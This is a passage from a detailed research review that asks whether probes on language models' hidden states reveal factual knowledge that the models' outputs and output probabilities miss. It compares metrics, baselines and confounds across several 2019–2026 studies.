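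| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. "Volvo" has a higher generation probability than every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correctly ranked pairs. "Volvo Buses" has the lowest probability of all six answers and adds none, so K is 3/8, or 0.375. Adjusting for length lowers K to 2/8, because "BMW Group" moves just ahead of "Volvo".

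P(True) does better. It scores "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and a tie counts as a failure. It scores "Volvo" above two wrong answers, so its K is 5/8, or 0.625. The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones, so its K and K* are both 1.

The probe's perfect score on this question does not establish that it found a stored fact. K depends only on the order of the scores. All six scores are below 0.5, so a tester who used the probe to judge each answer separately would reject them all, and "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". Both right answers contain the word "Volvo", which is in the question, and no wrong answer does. A scorer that only looked for a word from the question would have ranked all eight pairs correctly without using any facts about buses. The example shows how K works, but the evidence that probes find stored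 facts has to come from the whole set of questions.

### The size of the gap

The probe had a higher average K than any of the three external scorers for each of the four relations in each of the three models. All 12 differences were statistically significant, and the same was true of K*. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external scorer. This difference is relative, so if the best external scorer ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a probe with a 40% advantage would rank 70% correctly.

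The gap was 57% for Gemma and 48% for Mistral. It was only 14% for Llama, because P(True) worked well on that model. P(True) was the best external scorer in all 12 comparisons, so when asked, models could often recognise a right answer that they were unlikely to produce. A tester can therefore find much of what a model's answers leave out without looking inside it, by asking it to check answers as well as give them. Hidden knowledge in this experiment is only what the probe finds beyond what such external tests can show.

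Gekhman and colleagues also ran a smaller test, with 200 sampled answers per question, on Qwen3-32B, which has about four times as many weights as the other models. The probe's advantage was 12.5%, close to Llama's 14%. This is evidence that the gap is not limited to very small models, but it is weak evidence about how size affects the gap, because the four models came from different developers and differ in many other ways, including their training data.

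### Answers that never come up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to these samples by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that the model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

They then counted only cases in which the model's probability of generating the reference answer was also below 0.01, which made up 7.2% of the questions. A model may still be able to give an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of being missing from 1,000 samples. But a user who asks once, or even 20 times, is unlikely to see it.

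Some of these successes could be luck. If there are only four wrong answers, random ranking will put the right one first a fifth of the time. Luck is much less likely when there are many candidates. The researchers' figures imply more than 200 different answers per marriage question, so luck probably explains few of the successes there. It may explain more on questions with as few candidates as the one about the Volvo.

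The more important reservation is that adding the answer by hand changes the task. To recall "Volvo Buses", the model has to get from the B58 to the company's name, but the probe reads a hidden state that the model computes after someone has supplied the name. The weights might contain a link that works only from the company to the bus. The model would then encode something relevant but be unable to get from the question to the answer. In the terms of the philosophical accounts, the result is evidence of storage, and at most of recognition, but not of a disposition to recall.

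The stricter conditions also do not require P(True) to fail, so the 7.2% may include answers that the model would have confirmed if asked whether they were correct. A behavioural test that included such questions could find those facts even though they are missing from the model's answers.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the training after the initial text prediction may be responsible. This training may concentrate probability on a single answer, so that a right answer that used to be plausible almost never comes up, or it may favour fluent answers over accurate ones. They did not test either explanation.

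### Using the probe to choose answers

If the probe can recognise right answers, it should help a model give more of them. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each question and submitted the one the probe scored highest. The table gives the percentage of questions that each method got right.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
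| Most common answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest generation probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice from the sampled answers | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by a relative 12%, or 2.5 more correct answers per 100 questions. Adding the reference answer where it was missing would have raised accuracy by a further 40% of the greedy score, to 32.0%. This further gain is not achievable in practice, because adding the right answer requires already knowing it.

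As the last row shows, the models' samples included a right answer for 44.3% of questions, but the probe picked one for only 23.7%. So the probe missed a right answer in the sample for about 21 questions in 100, compared with about 8 in 100 for which it would have chosen the right answer if the model had produced it. Gekhman and colleagues note that the model may have guessed many of the answers the probe missed. If so, a right answer somewhere among 1,000 samples is weak evidence that the model encodes the fact.

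Gemma had the largest gap in K, but the probe improved its accuracy the least, by one percentage point. This can happen because K depends on how all the right and wrong candidates are ranked against each other, while accuracy depends only on which candidate is ranked first. Suppose a question has two right and three wrong candidates. One model ranks one right answer first and the other last, so it gets three of the six pairs right. Another ranks a wrong answer first, followed by both right ones, and gets four pairs right. The second model has the higher K, but only the first would answer correctly. A large amount of hidden knowledge, as measured by K, therefore does not mean that a developer could use it to greatly improve the model's answers.

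### How far the comparison reaches

Gekhman and colleagues call their results a lower bound, since a better probe might find more knowledge than theirs did. That is true of the knowledge in the hidden states, but not of the gap between internal and external knowledge, because a better external scorer would make the gap smaller. None of the three external scorers they tried was trained for the task, while the probe was trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers. A classifier trained on output probabilities would also count as external under their definition, but they did not test one. They also did not look for the right answer among the high-probability candidates in the model's token distributions, where *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* often found it even when the model had answered wrongly.

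The same problem affects some later evidence. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that probes consistently chose the right option more often than the models did. But Gekhman and colleagues' condition requires probes to beat the best possible use of a model's output probabilities, which is harder than beating the model's own choice.

The researchers' definition averages over all wordings of a question, but they used only one wording of each to save computation. Gemma might have put "Volvo" first if the question had mentioned a bus. To find out whether a fact is hidden from behavioural tests in general, and not only from one question, someone would have to try such wordings before looking inside the model. More wordings could also lower the probe's score. The researchers did not check whether it ranks the answers the same way when the wording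 changes.

The models were small even by the standards of 2025, and far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages show that such a gap can exist but not how large it is in current models. Repeating the experiment on the leading models would be expensive, because it needs hundreds of judged answers to each question, and outsiders could not repeat it on models whose developers do not give access to hidden states.

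There is also no independent check on which facts the models had a chance to learn. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises studies of both outputs and hidden states because they rarely examine what a model saw in training. A probe might rank the right author first without relying on a stored fact, for example because the hidden state reflects that a Norwegian name suits a Norwegian title. Taking the wrong answers from the model's own samples makes this less likely, since many of those would probably be Norwegian names too. But without the training data, nobody can tell whether the model was trained on text that names the book's author.

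## Is the missing answer already in the output probabilities?

Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with three simple scores computed from a model's output probabilities. The probabilities contain far more information than those scores capture, and a tester can use them without reading hidden states. If a better use of the probabilities would find the same facts as the probe, behavioural tests could find those facts too.

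### Asking and measuring

Linguists faced a similar problem when they tested models on grammar. To test whether a model prefers "every child has studied" to "every child have studied", they can either ask it or measure the probabilities it gives each wording. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models from Google and OpenAI. The tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words, and recognising grammatical sentences. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as asking. The two methods also agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction.

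Hu and Levy concluded that wrong answers to questions about grammar do not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They suggested treating the model's output probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a language model's failures reflect its competence directly because, unlike a person who makes a slip, it gains nothing from more time. Hu and Levy replied that examples in the prompt, or written reasoning before the answer, can correct such errors.

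Measuring probabilities directly does not have the same advantage for facts. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, asking a model whether an answer was correct worked better than measuring the answer's probability. A likely reason is that ungrammatical sentences are rare in training text, so models give them low probabilities, whereas a true answer can be improbable just because of its wording, as "Volvo Buses" was.

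The models Hu and Levy tested also did better when asked to choose the better of two sentences than when asked whether a single sentence was good. Judging a single sentence requires a cut-off between good and bad, while comparing two does not. A badly placed cut-off could therefore make a model misjudge single sentences even if its probabilities rank them well.

### A model that always answers YES

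In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme case of a misplaced cut-off. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion weights, whether a candidate conclusion followed from an argument's premises. Of the 1,200 conclusions, 600 were valid and 600 differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%.

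A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments had 30 different logical structures. The researchers trained the probe on 29 of them, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 30, so the probe could not succeed by memorising a structure.

They then compared the model's own scores for the two possible answers:

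margin = score for YES − score for NO

Without any training, the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, so most of what the probe found was already in the output probabilities.

The model still failed because of where the threshold lies. When restricted to the two words, it outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.2, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.6 and 2.2. Both valid conclusions rank above both invalid ones, so the AUROC is 1. But all four margins are above zero, so the model outputs YES four times and is right only twice. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3 would make all four answers correct.

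The real margins overlapped more, but all 1,200 were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold, about 2.93, and always tested it on a structure they had not used to fit it. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labelled answers, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid, which a tester can arrange but an ordinary user cannot.

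Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as moving the threshold. The examples lowered the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to about 82%. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mainly shifted the margins and did little to improve their order. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%, more than moving the threshold could achieve.

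Even a tester who sees only the answers could detect this problem in principle. A margin of 2.93 corresponds to a probability of about 5% for NO. If the program samples answers from the output probabilities, NO will come up occasionally, and more often for invalid conclusions. Greedy decoding hides this difference because it always gives YES.

The threshold also explained much of the effect of changing the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, using five models from three families. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), while the AUROC of the margins changed much less. In another 30 combinations, the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With one order of the options,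 the 4B model's margins had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning that they almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones, which moving the threshold cannot correct.

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training after the initial text-prediction stage might cause the gap they found. The 0.6B model answered YES almost every time even before its instruction training, so that training did not cause this threshold problem.

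Larger models in the same family had a better threshold, but one of them failed in another way.

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

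The 8B model scored lower on logic than the 4B model in free-form answers because it sometimes failed to follow the answer format. Of its 1,200 answers, 113 contained neither YES nor NO, and it got 93.7% of the others right. The drop disappeared when the researchers allowed only those two words.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three explanations for answers that are no better than chance.

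| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What should improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold, or a prompt that has the same effect |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | A method with access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither of these |

The 0.6B model was in between. It was mostly miscalibrated, but the probe's AUROC was still about 0.08 higher than the margin's. Whether information counts as "absent" depends on the probe, since a linear probe can miss what a more complex one would find.

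The researchers built a second task to check that their method could return a negative result. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. Each wrong position is the correct endpoint of another path in the set, so the position alone does not indicate whether the answer is right. The logic task lacked this safeguard. Adding a negation to a conclusion can make it sound implausible whatever the premises are, and a probe on hidden states computed without the premises still reached an AUROC of 0.817.

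The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Both are close to chance (0.5), so there was almost no signal to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The results on the short paths count against Villuri and colleagues' broader claim that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the outputs. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the margin had 83% of the probe's signal on the logic task but only 43% on the short paths, where the model could partly do the task and implausible wording could not help.

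### Clues in the wording

A probe can also do well because of visible features of the answer. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, then compared probes with a classifier that used only ten visible features, such as length, format and completeness. For the 4B model under strict grading, the classifier predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which can be spotted without access to the hidden states.

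Grading by keywords made the problem worse. When the researchers counted a conclusion as correct if it contained enough of the expected keywords, 15.7% passed, but only 5.5% passed when two leading language models judged them strictly. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and style, so a probe that detects length and style can seem to detect correctness.

This objection is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues' results, because the answers in their study were short names and the classifiers they trained on text alone did no better than guessing. But many other studies of probes let models write answers freely and did not check what could be predicted from the text alone.

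Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such clues. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to detect whether the added word was right. They balanced the set so that neither the answer's text nor the added word alone could predict whether the word was right. Their probes still reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76 on trivia questions in three small models. However, a probe could combine the two clues. If short answers are usually right, it could learn to classify "True" as right after a short answer and "False" as right after a long one. Their best probes were non-linear, which makes them good at learning such combinations, so the balancing does not fully rule out this shortcut.

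### The right token further down the list

A yes-or-no question has only two answers to compare. For an open question, a tester can look through the most probable tokens for the right one. A model asked for the capital of Washington state might answer "Seattle" but still give "Olympia" a high probability. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* measures this with Hits@k:

Hits@k = questions with a match among the k most probable tokens ÷ all questions

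Llama-3-8B had a reported Hits@1 of 17.2% and Hits@5 of 57.9% on questions drawn from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The paper's detailed results give lower Hits@5 figures, 48.3% for the best-known subjects and 36.9% for the least-known. Hits@100 for the best-known subjects is 90.5%.

How much of this is knowledge depends on the matching rule, which is generous. A token matches if it shares at least three consecutive characters with the right answer. If the answer is "Boardwalk", "Garden" matches because both contain "ard". "Garden" is also a likely word in the name of a music venue, so it might well be high on the list for the Oasis question.

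The researchers did not measure how often such matches happen by chance. Suppose that each token has a 1% chance of matching by accident, independently of the others. At least one of five tokens would match for about 5% of questions, and at least one of 100 would match for about 63%. Chance matches are therefore a much smaller problem for the k = 5 results than for the k = 100 results. The researchers defend Hits@k by pointing out that the gap appears across subject areas and that Hits@k ranks models differently from accuracy, but both could also be true if many of the matches were accidental.

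Some of their results fit that explanation. On questions about books, Llama-3-8B has a Hits@100 of 67.8% and Llama-3-70B only 44.2%, although the larger model would be expected to have learned more. The researchers conclude that larger models do not necessarily have richer memories. Accidental matches could also distort comparisons between models, because larger vocabularies tend to contain longer tokens, which are more likely to share three characters with an answer by chance. Comparing each list of tokens with the right answers to other questions of the same kind would give an estimate of how often such matches occur. Only matches above that rate would be evidence about the model's knowledge of the fact in question.

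Even an exact match can be a guess. Asked for the capital of Washington state, a model that encodes only the names of the state's cities might list Seattle, Spokane, Tacoma and Olympia without linking Olympia to the state government. Gekhman and colleagues' K would count ranking Olympia below Seattle as a failure, while Hits@5 would count the list as a success because Olympia is in the top five.

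The same study has better evidence on a narrower point. Its prompt told models to say "unsure" if they did not know, and one of its two worked examples answered "unsure". More than half of Llama-3-8B's responses to the DBpedia questions were uninformative, such as "unsure" or an empty string. The researchers then removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens from the list of candidate tokens, added the most probable remaining token to the prompt, and let the model continue. This token came from the model's own probabilities, so adding it did not reveal the answer.

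When the option to say "unsure" was removed, Llama-3-70B's share of correct answers about the best-known subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, while Mistral-7B's rose only from 16.5% to 16.7%. The option can therefore suppress correct answers, though by very different amounts in different models. This resembles the threshold problem, since a prompt that makes "unsure" more probable for every question will hide some right answers along with the wrong ones. But the researchers report the correct answers gained without the wrong ones added. A model that has to guess will sometimes be right, so the gain is an upper limit on the number of known answers that "unsure" had suppressed.

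### What remains of the 40% gap

A misplaced threshold cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' average gap of 40%. K depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged. Their best external scorer, P(True), ranks answers in the same order as a margin between "correct" and "incorrect" would, so the 40% is the probe's average gain over a measure much like the one Villuri and colleagues recommend.

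On the same relative scale, Villuri and colleagues' probe outperformed the margin by 9% for the 0.6B model and 1% for the 8B model. Both figures are far below the 40%, although the comparison is rough because an AUROC pools answers to different questions and K does not.

The choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 12.5% on Gekhman and colleagues' factual questions, while Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, had a gap of about 1% on logic. The model still matters within a single task, since Gemma's gap on the factual questions was four times Llama's.

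*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) found that a classifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states beat the model's output probabilities on reasoning but not on facts. On eight reasoning benchmarks, the classifier was right 73.1% of the time on average, compared with 55.1% for choosing the most probable answer. On three sets of factual completions, the output probabilities did better, by between 5 and 14 percentage points.

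The source of the wrong answers may matter more than whether the task is about logic or facts. In those factual sets, somebody had changed one fact in a fluent, correct text. Such a change tends to make the text less probable, so it is easy to separate wrong answers from right ones by their output probabilities. This is harder with the wrong answers that Gekhman and colleagues used, because they were sampled from the model itself and were therefore already probable.

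Difficulty probably matters too. On the logic task, the margins of the 4B and 8B models already had a nearly perfect AUROC, which left the probe little room to improve on them. The models Gekhman and colleagues tested answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly. The short maze paths were also hard for the 0.6B model, and the probe's advantage over the margin was larger there than on the logic task.

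The comparison was also unequal because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe but none of the external scorers. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that probes answered questions more accurately than the output probabilities did in two older models, but in most disagreements the probe, the output probabilities or both were uncertain. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. When the researchers trained one of the models to answer such questions, its outputs beat the probe on two of three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points. This suggests that some of a probe's advantage can come from being trained for the task, but it does not prove that the original outputs contained the answers, because the training changed the model's weights.

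A trained external scorer could do anything that a probe on the final hidden state can do. Llama-3-8B computes about 128,000 token scores from a final hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Because there are so many more scores than unknowns, someone who has all the output probabilities can generally work backwards to that hidden state and apply the probe to it. Under Gekhman and colleagues' strict definition, only information in earlier layers or at other positions that doesn't reach the final hidden state could then count as hidden.

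Other researchers think the problem lies in how a model turns its hidden states into an answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* compared the part of the hidden states from which a probe can read the right option with the part that determines the model's choice. Across eight benchmarks, the gap in Llama-3.1-8B was larger where these two parts were less aligned (rank correlation 0.976). The correlation was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B (0.619) and could have been due to chance. Villuri and colleagues found some misalignment in their 0.6B model but none in the 4B model. Misalignment would change how the model ranks the answers, so it could produce a gap in K, which a threshold could not.

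### An experiment that could decide

The two studies differ in task, baselines and models, so neither can separate the effects of the three. An experiment could do so by giving the same models both factual questions and logical arguments, with several candidate answers to each. In both tasks, the wrong candidates should come from the models' own samples. The arguments should also be hard enough that the margin ranks answers about as well as it does for the factual questions.

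They would then compare three scorers on K. The first would be the margin between "correct" and "incorrect", averaged over several wordings. They should use the raw margin, because probabilities can round to the same number and create ties. The second would be an external scorer trained on the full output probabilities. The third would be a probe trained on the same labelled questions, with access to every layer.

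If the trained external scorer matched the probe, the gap would have come from weak baselines, and a behavioural test could have found the facts. If the probe still beat the scorer on facts but not on equally difficult arguments, that would suggest the gap is specific to recalling facts. If a particular model showed the gap on both tasks, the explanation would lie in how its developers built or trained it.

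Present evidence favours the baselines and the difficulty of the questions as explanations over a general difference between facts and logic. Some of the 40% would probably disappear in a fairer comparison, but the results on short maze paths suggest that a probe can find information that a simple margin misses. The experiment would also need models whose developers reveal the output probabilities. Hu and Levy note that OpenAI removed the option to obtain arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models. If testers can see only a model's answers, they have to estimate the probabilities from repeated samples, which works for a 5% chance of NO but not for an answer that never comes up in 1,000 attempts.

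## Does a readable internal signal show knowledge the model can use?

Even if a probe beat every possible external scorer, it would show only that the hidden states contain information about which answer is right. On the use account of knowing, that information must also affect what the model does. Hidden states contain a lot of information that may never affect an answer. The model computes them from the text of the question, so a classifier with enough labelled examples could probably learn to tell from them how long the question is or whether it mentions a city, even if neither affects the reply.

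A successful probe may also have computed part of the answer itself. If the hidden state is little more than a copy of the text, the probe may have learned from its training examples how to get from the text to the answer. Its success would then be evidence about the probe and the data, not about what the model has stored.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Researchers ran into both problems when they used probes to study grammar. Suppose a probe uses the hidden state at each word to predict whether the word is a noun or a verb, and is right 95% of the time. The model may have identified the parts of speech. But the hidden state also identifies the word, so the probe may instead have memorised that "dog" is usually a noun.

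Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model could not have worked out arbitrary labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two results selectivity:

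selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% is weak evidence about the model. "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) found that complex probes could be much less selective than linear ones while scoring about the same on the real task.

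Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the probe's training questions out of the test to guard against memorising. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) illustrates the risk of allowing such overlap. Li, Ma and Wang asked two small models for the catalogue identifiers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, then trained classifiers to spot identifiers that do not exist. The same identifiers could appear in the training and test data, so a classifier that saw only the identifiers could learn which ones were fake. For Qwen2.5-7B, such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.983.

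Li and colleagues then added hidden states to a baseline that combined the text, the output probabilities and repeated samples. The AUROC rose by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B, though it was already so high that it could hardly rise further. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, where there was more room for improvement, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the model's full response.

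A probe can pass such controls and still read something the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In some of their training data, a property such as verb tense was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still read the property from the trained models with accuracy well above chance, largely because it was already in the word representations the models started with. In an artificial version of the task, models encoded a property even though the researchers had distributed it at random.

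In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested directly whether BERT, an older language model, uses the properties that probes can read from its hidden states. They trained a linear probe to read a property, deleted the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none could read the property. They then ran the rest of BERT on the altered hidden states and measured how much its word predictions changed. Because any damage to a hidden state might change the predictions, they also tried deleting the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property changed the predictions.

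The same procedure could test a correctness signal. If deleting the directions the probe uses makes the model's answers worse, and deleting random directions does not, the model was probably relying on the signal or on something closely linked to it. If nothing changes, the conclusion is less clear, because the model might hold the same information in a form that linear probes miss, or recompute it in a later layer.

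### Easy questions

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly might just recognise easy questions. To check this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on hidden states recorded at the end of each question, before any answer, to predict whether a particular model would get it right. Some probes used that model's own hidden states, and others used those of a different model of similar size, which could indicate how hard the question was but not what was happening inside the model that had to answer it.

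On the full test sets, another model's hidden states predicted a model's success about as well as its own did for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics. But the two models being compared were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but none in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later layers, which fits Geva and colleagues' account of how models retrieve facts.

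A model's hidden states contain some information about its own recall, but a probe can do well on an ordinary test without it. The 5% may also overstate how much information there is, because on questions where two models differ, anything the second model's hidden states reveal about its own success pushes a probe that reads them toward the wrong prediction about the first model.

Other studies have controlled for simpler predictors of correctness. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less over features of the prompt, such as the question's category. Within the obscure category, they made the prediction 2.5 points worse. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) controlled for the confidence of the output. This removed 60.3% of the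 probes' signal on average across 14 models, and the rest could not be recovered from the output.

This problem affects Gekhman and colleagues' K less, because K compares answers to the same question, so difficulty doesn't vary between them. A probe could still be detecting some property of the answer other than its correctness.

### Recall that leads to a wrong answer

One possibility is that the signal tracks whether the model is drawing on a strong association. A model may complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which is right, and then complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" too. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that much the same internal process produces both answers, so hidden states should be of little help in telling them apart. If the model knows nothing about the person and guesses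 a city, the process should differ.

They put 12,293 factual prompts to each of two small models. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error associated, because it depended heavily on the subject. Otherwise they called it unassociated. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

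The table gives AUROCs for separating each kind of error from right answers.

| What the detector used | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
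| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

This pattern is partly due to how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined unassociated errors as those that depended little on the subject, so these were bound to look unlike ordinary recall. However, they also corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last position, a test they had not used to sort the errors, and this affected associated errors much as it affected correct answers.

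The hidden states do contain some information about truth. For associated errors in Llama, the probe reached 0.69, while the answer's probability, the simplest output measure, was no better than guessing. However, the probe's signal is far too weak for a tester to judge whether any particular answer is right.

The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors.

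Associated errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. A model would make an associated error if it placed Oasis's first show at Manchester Academy because of the band's strong link with Manchester. A probe might then correctly detect that the model is recalling something about Oasis without detecting that it has recalled the wrong venue.

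### The model's own verdict

A correctness probe might detect whether the model would endorse an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. The two usually go together, because models tend to endorse right answers more often than wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, therefore looked for cases where they differ, such as when a model calculates 14 × 14 as 197 and then judges that answer correct.

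Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models with up to 14 billion weights. The questions were about mathematics and film actors. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept only the pairs in which, for each answer, the model gave at least 70% probability to either "Yes" or "No". Lu recorded the hidden states at the end of each answer, before the model saw the question about correctness.

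The simplest version of the test subtracts the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The result is a direction, and a new answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along it. If the direction tracks correctness, right answers that the model rejected should score higher than wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu fitted the direction on each of two subjects and applied it to the other, for all four models. In all eight tests, the wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

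Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and for self-judgement. When applied to the other subject, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's verdict with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction had AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones on these conflicting cases. Even within a single subject, it beat chance in only one of eight cases. The difference between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted for the answers' probability and length.

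Lu selected answers that the model had confidently misjudged, so these cases do not show how often a probe goes wrong in ordinary use. Directions based on averages are also cruder than trained probes. But the result matters for hidden knowledge, because a tester can find out how a model judges an answer by asking it, as P(True) does, without using hidden states.

Gekhman and colleagues' probe beat P(True) in all 12 comparisons, which is some evidence that it detected more than the model's verdict. But it may have detected a finer-grained version of the same verdict. Cases like Lu's would help to decide, because if the probe still ranked the right answer first when the model confidently rejected it, the model's verdict could not explain the ranking.

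### Unfamiliar wording and weak baselines

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the signal persists when a statement's form changes but its meaning does not. They added typos and stray punctuation to true and false statements, rearranged the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes separated simple true statements from false ones with AUROCs of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the wording became less probable under the model, and similar declines appeared across ten models and four datasets.

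Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered text each time, so poor generalisation by the probes cannot explain this. Using the same method, they found that a non-linear probe separated true from false statements equally well when the statements were negated. This suggests that earlier probes failed on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" because of a flaw in the probes, not in the model's hidden states.

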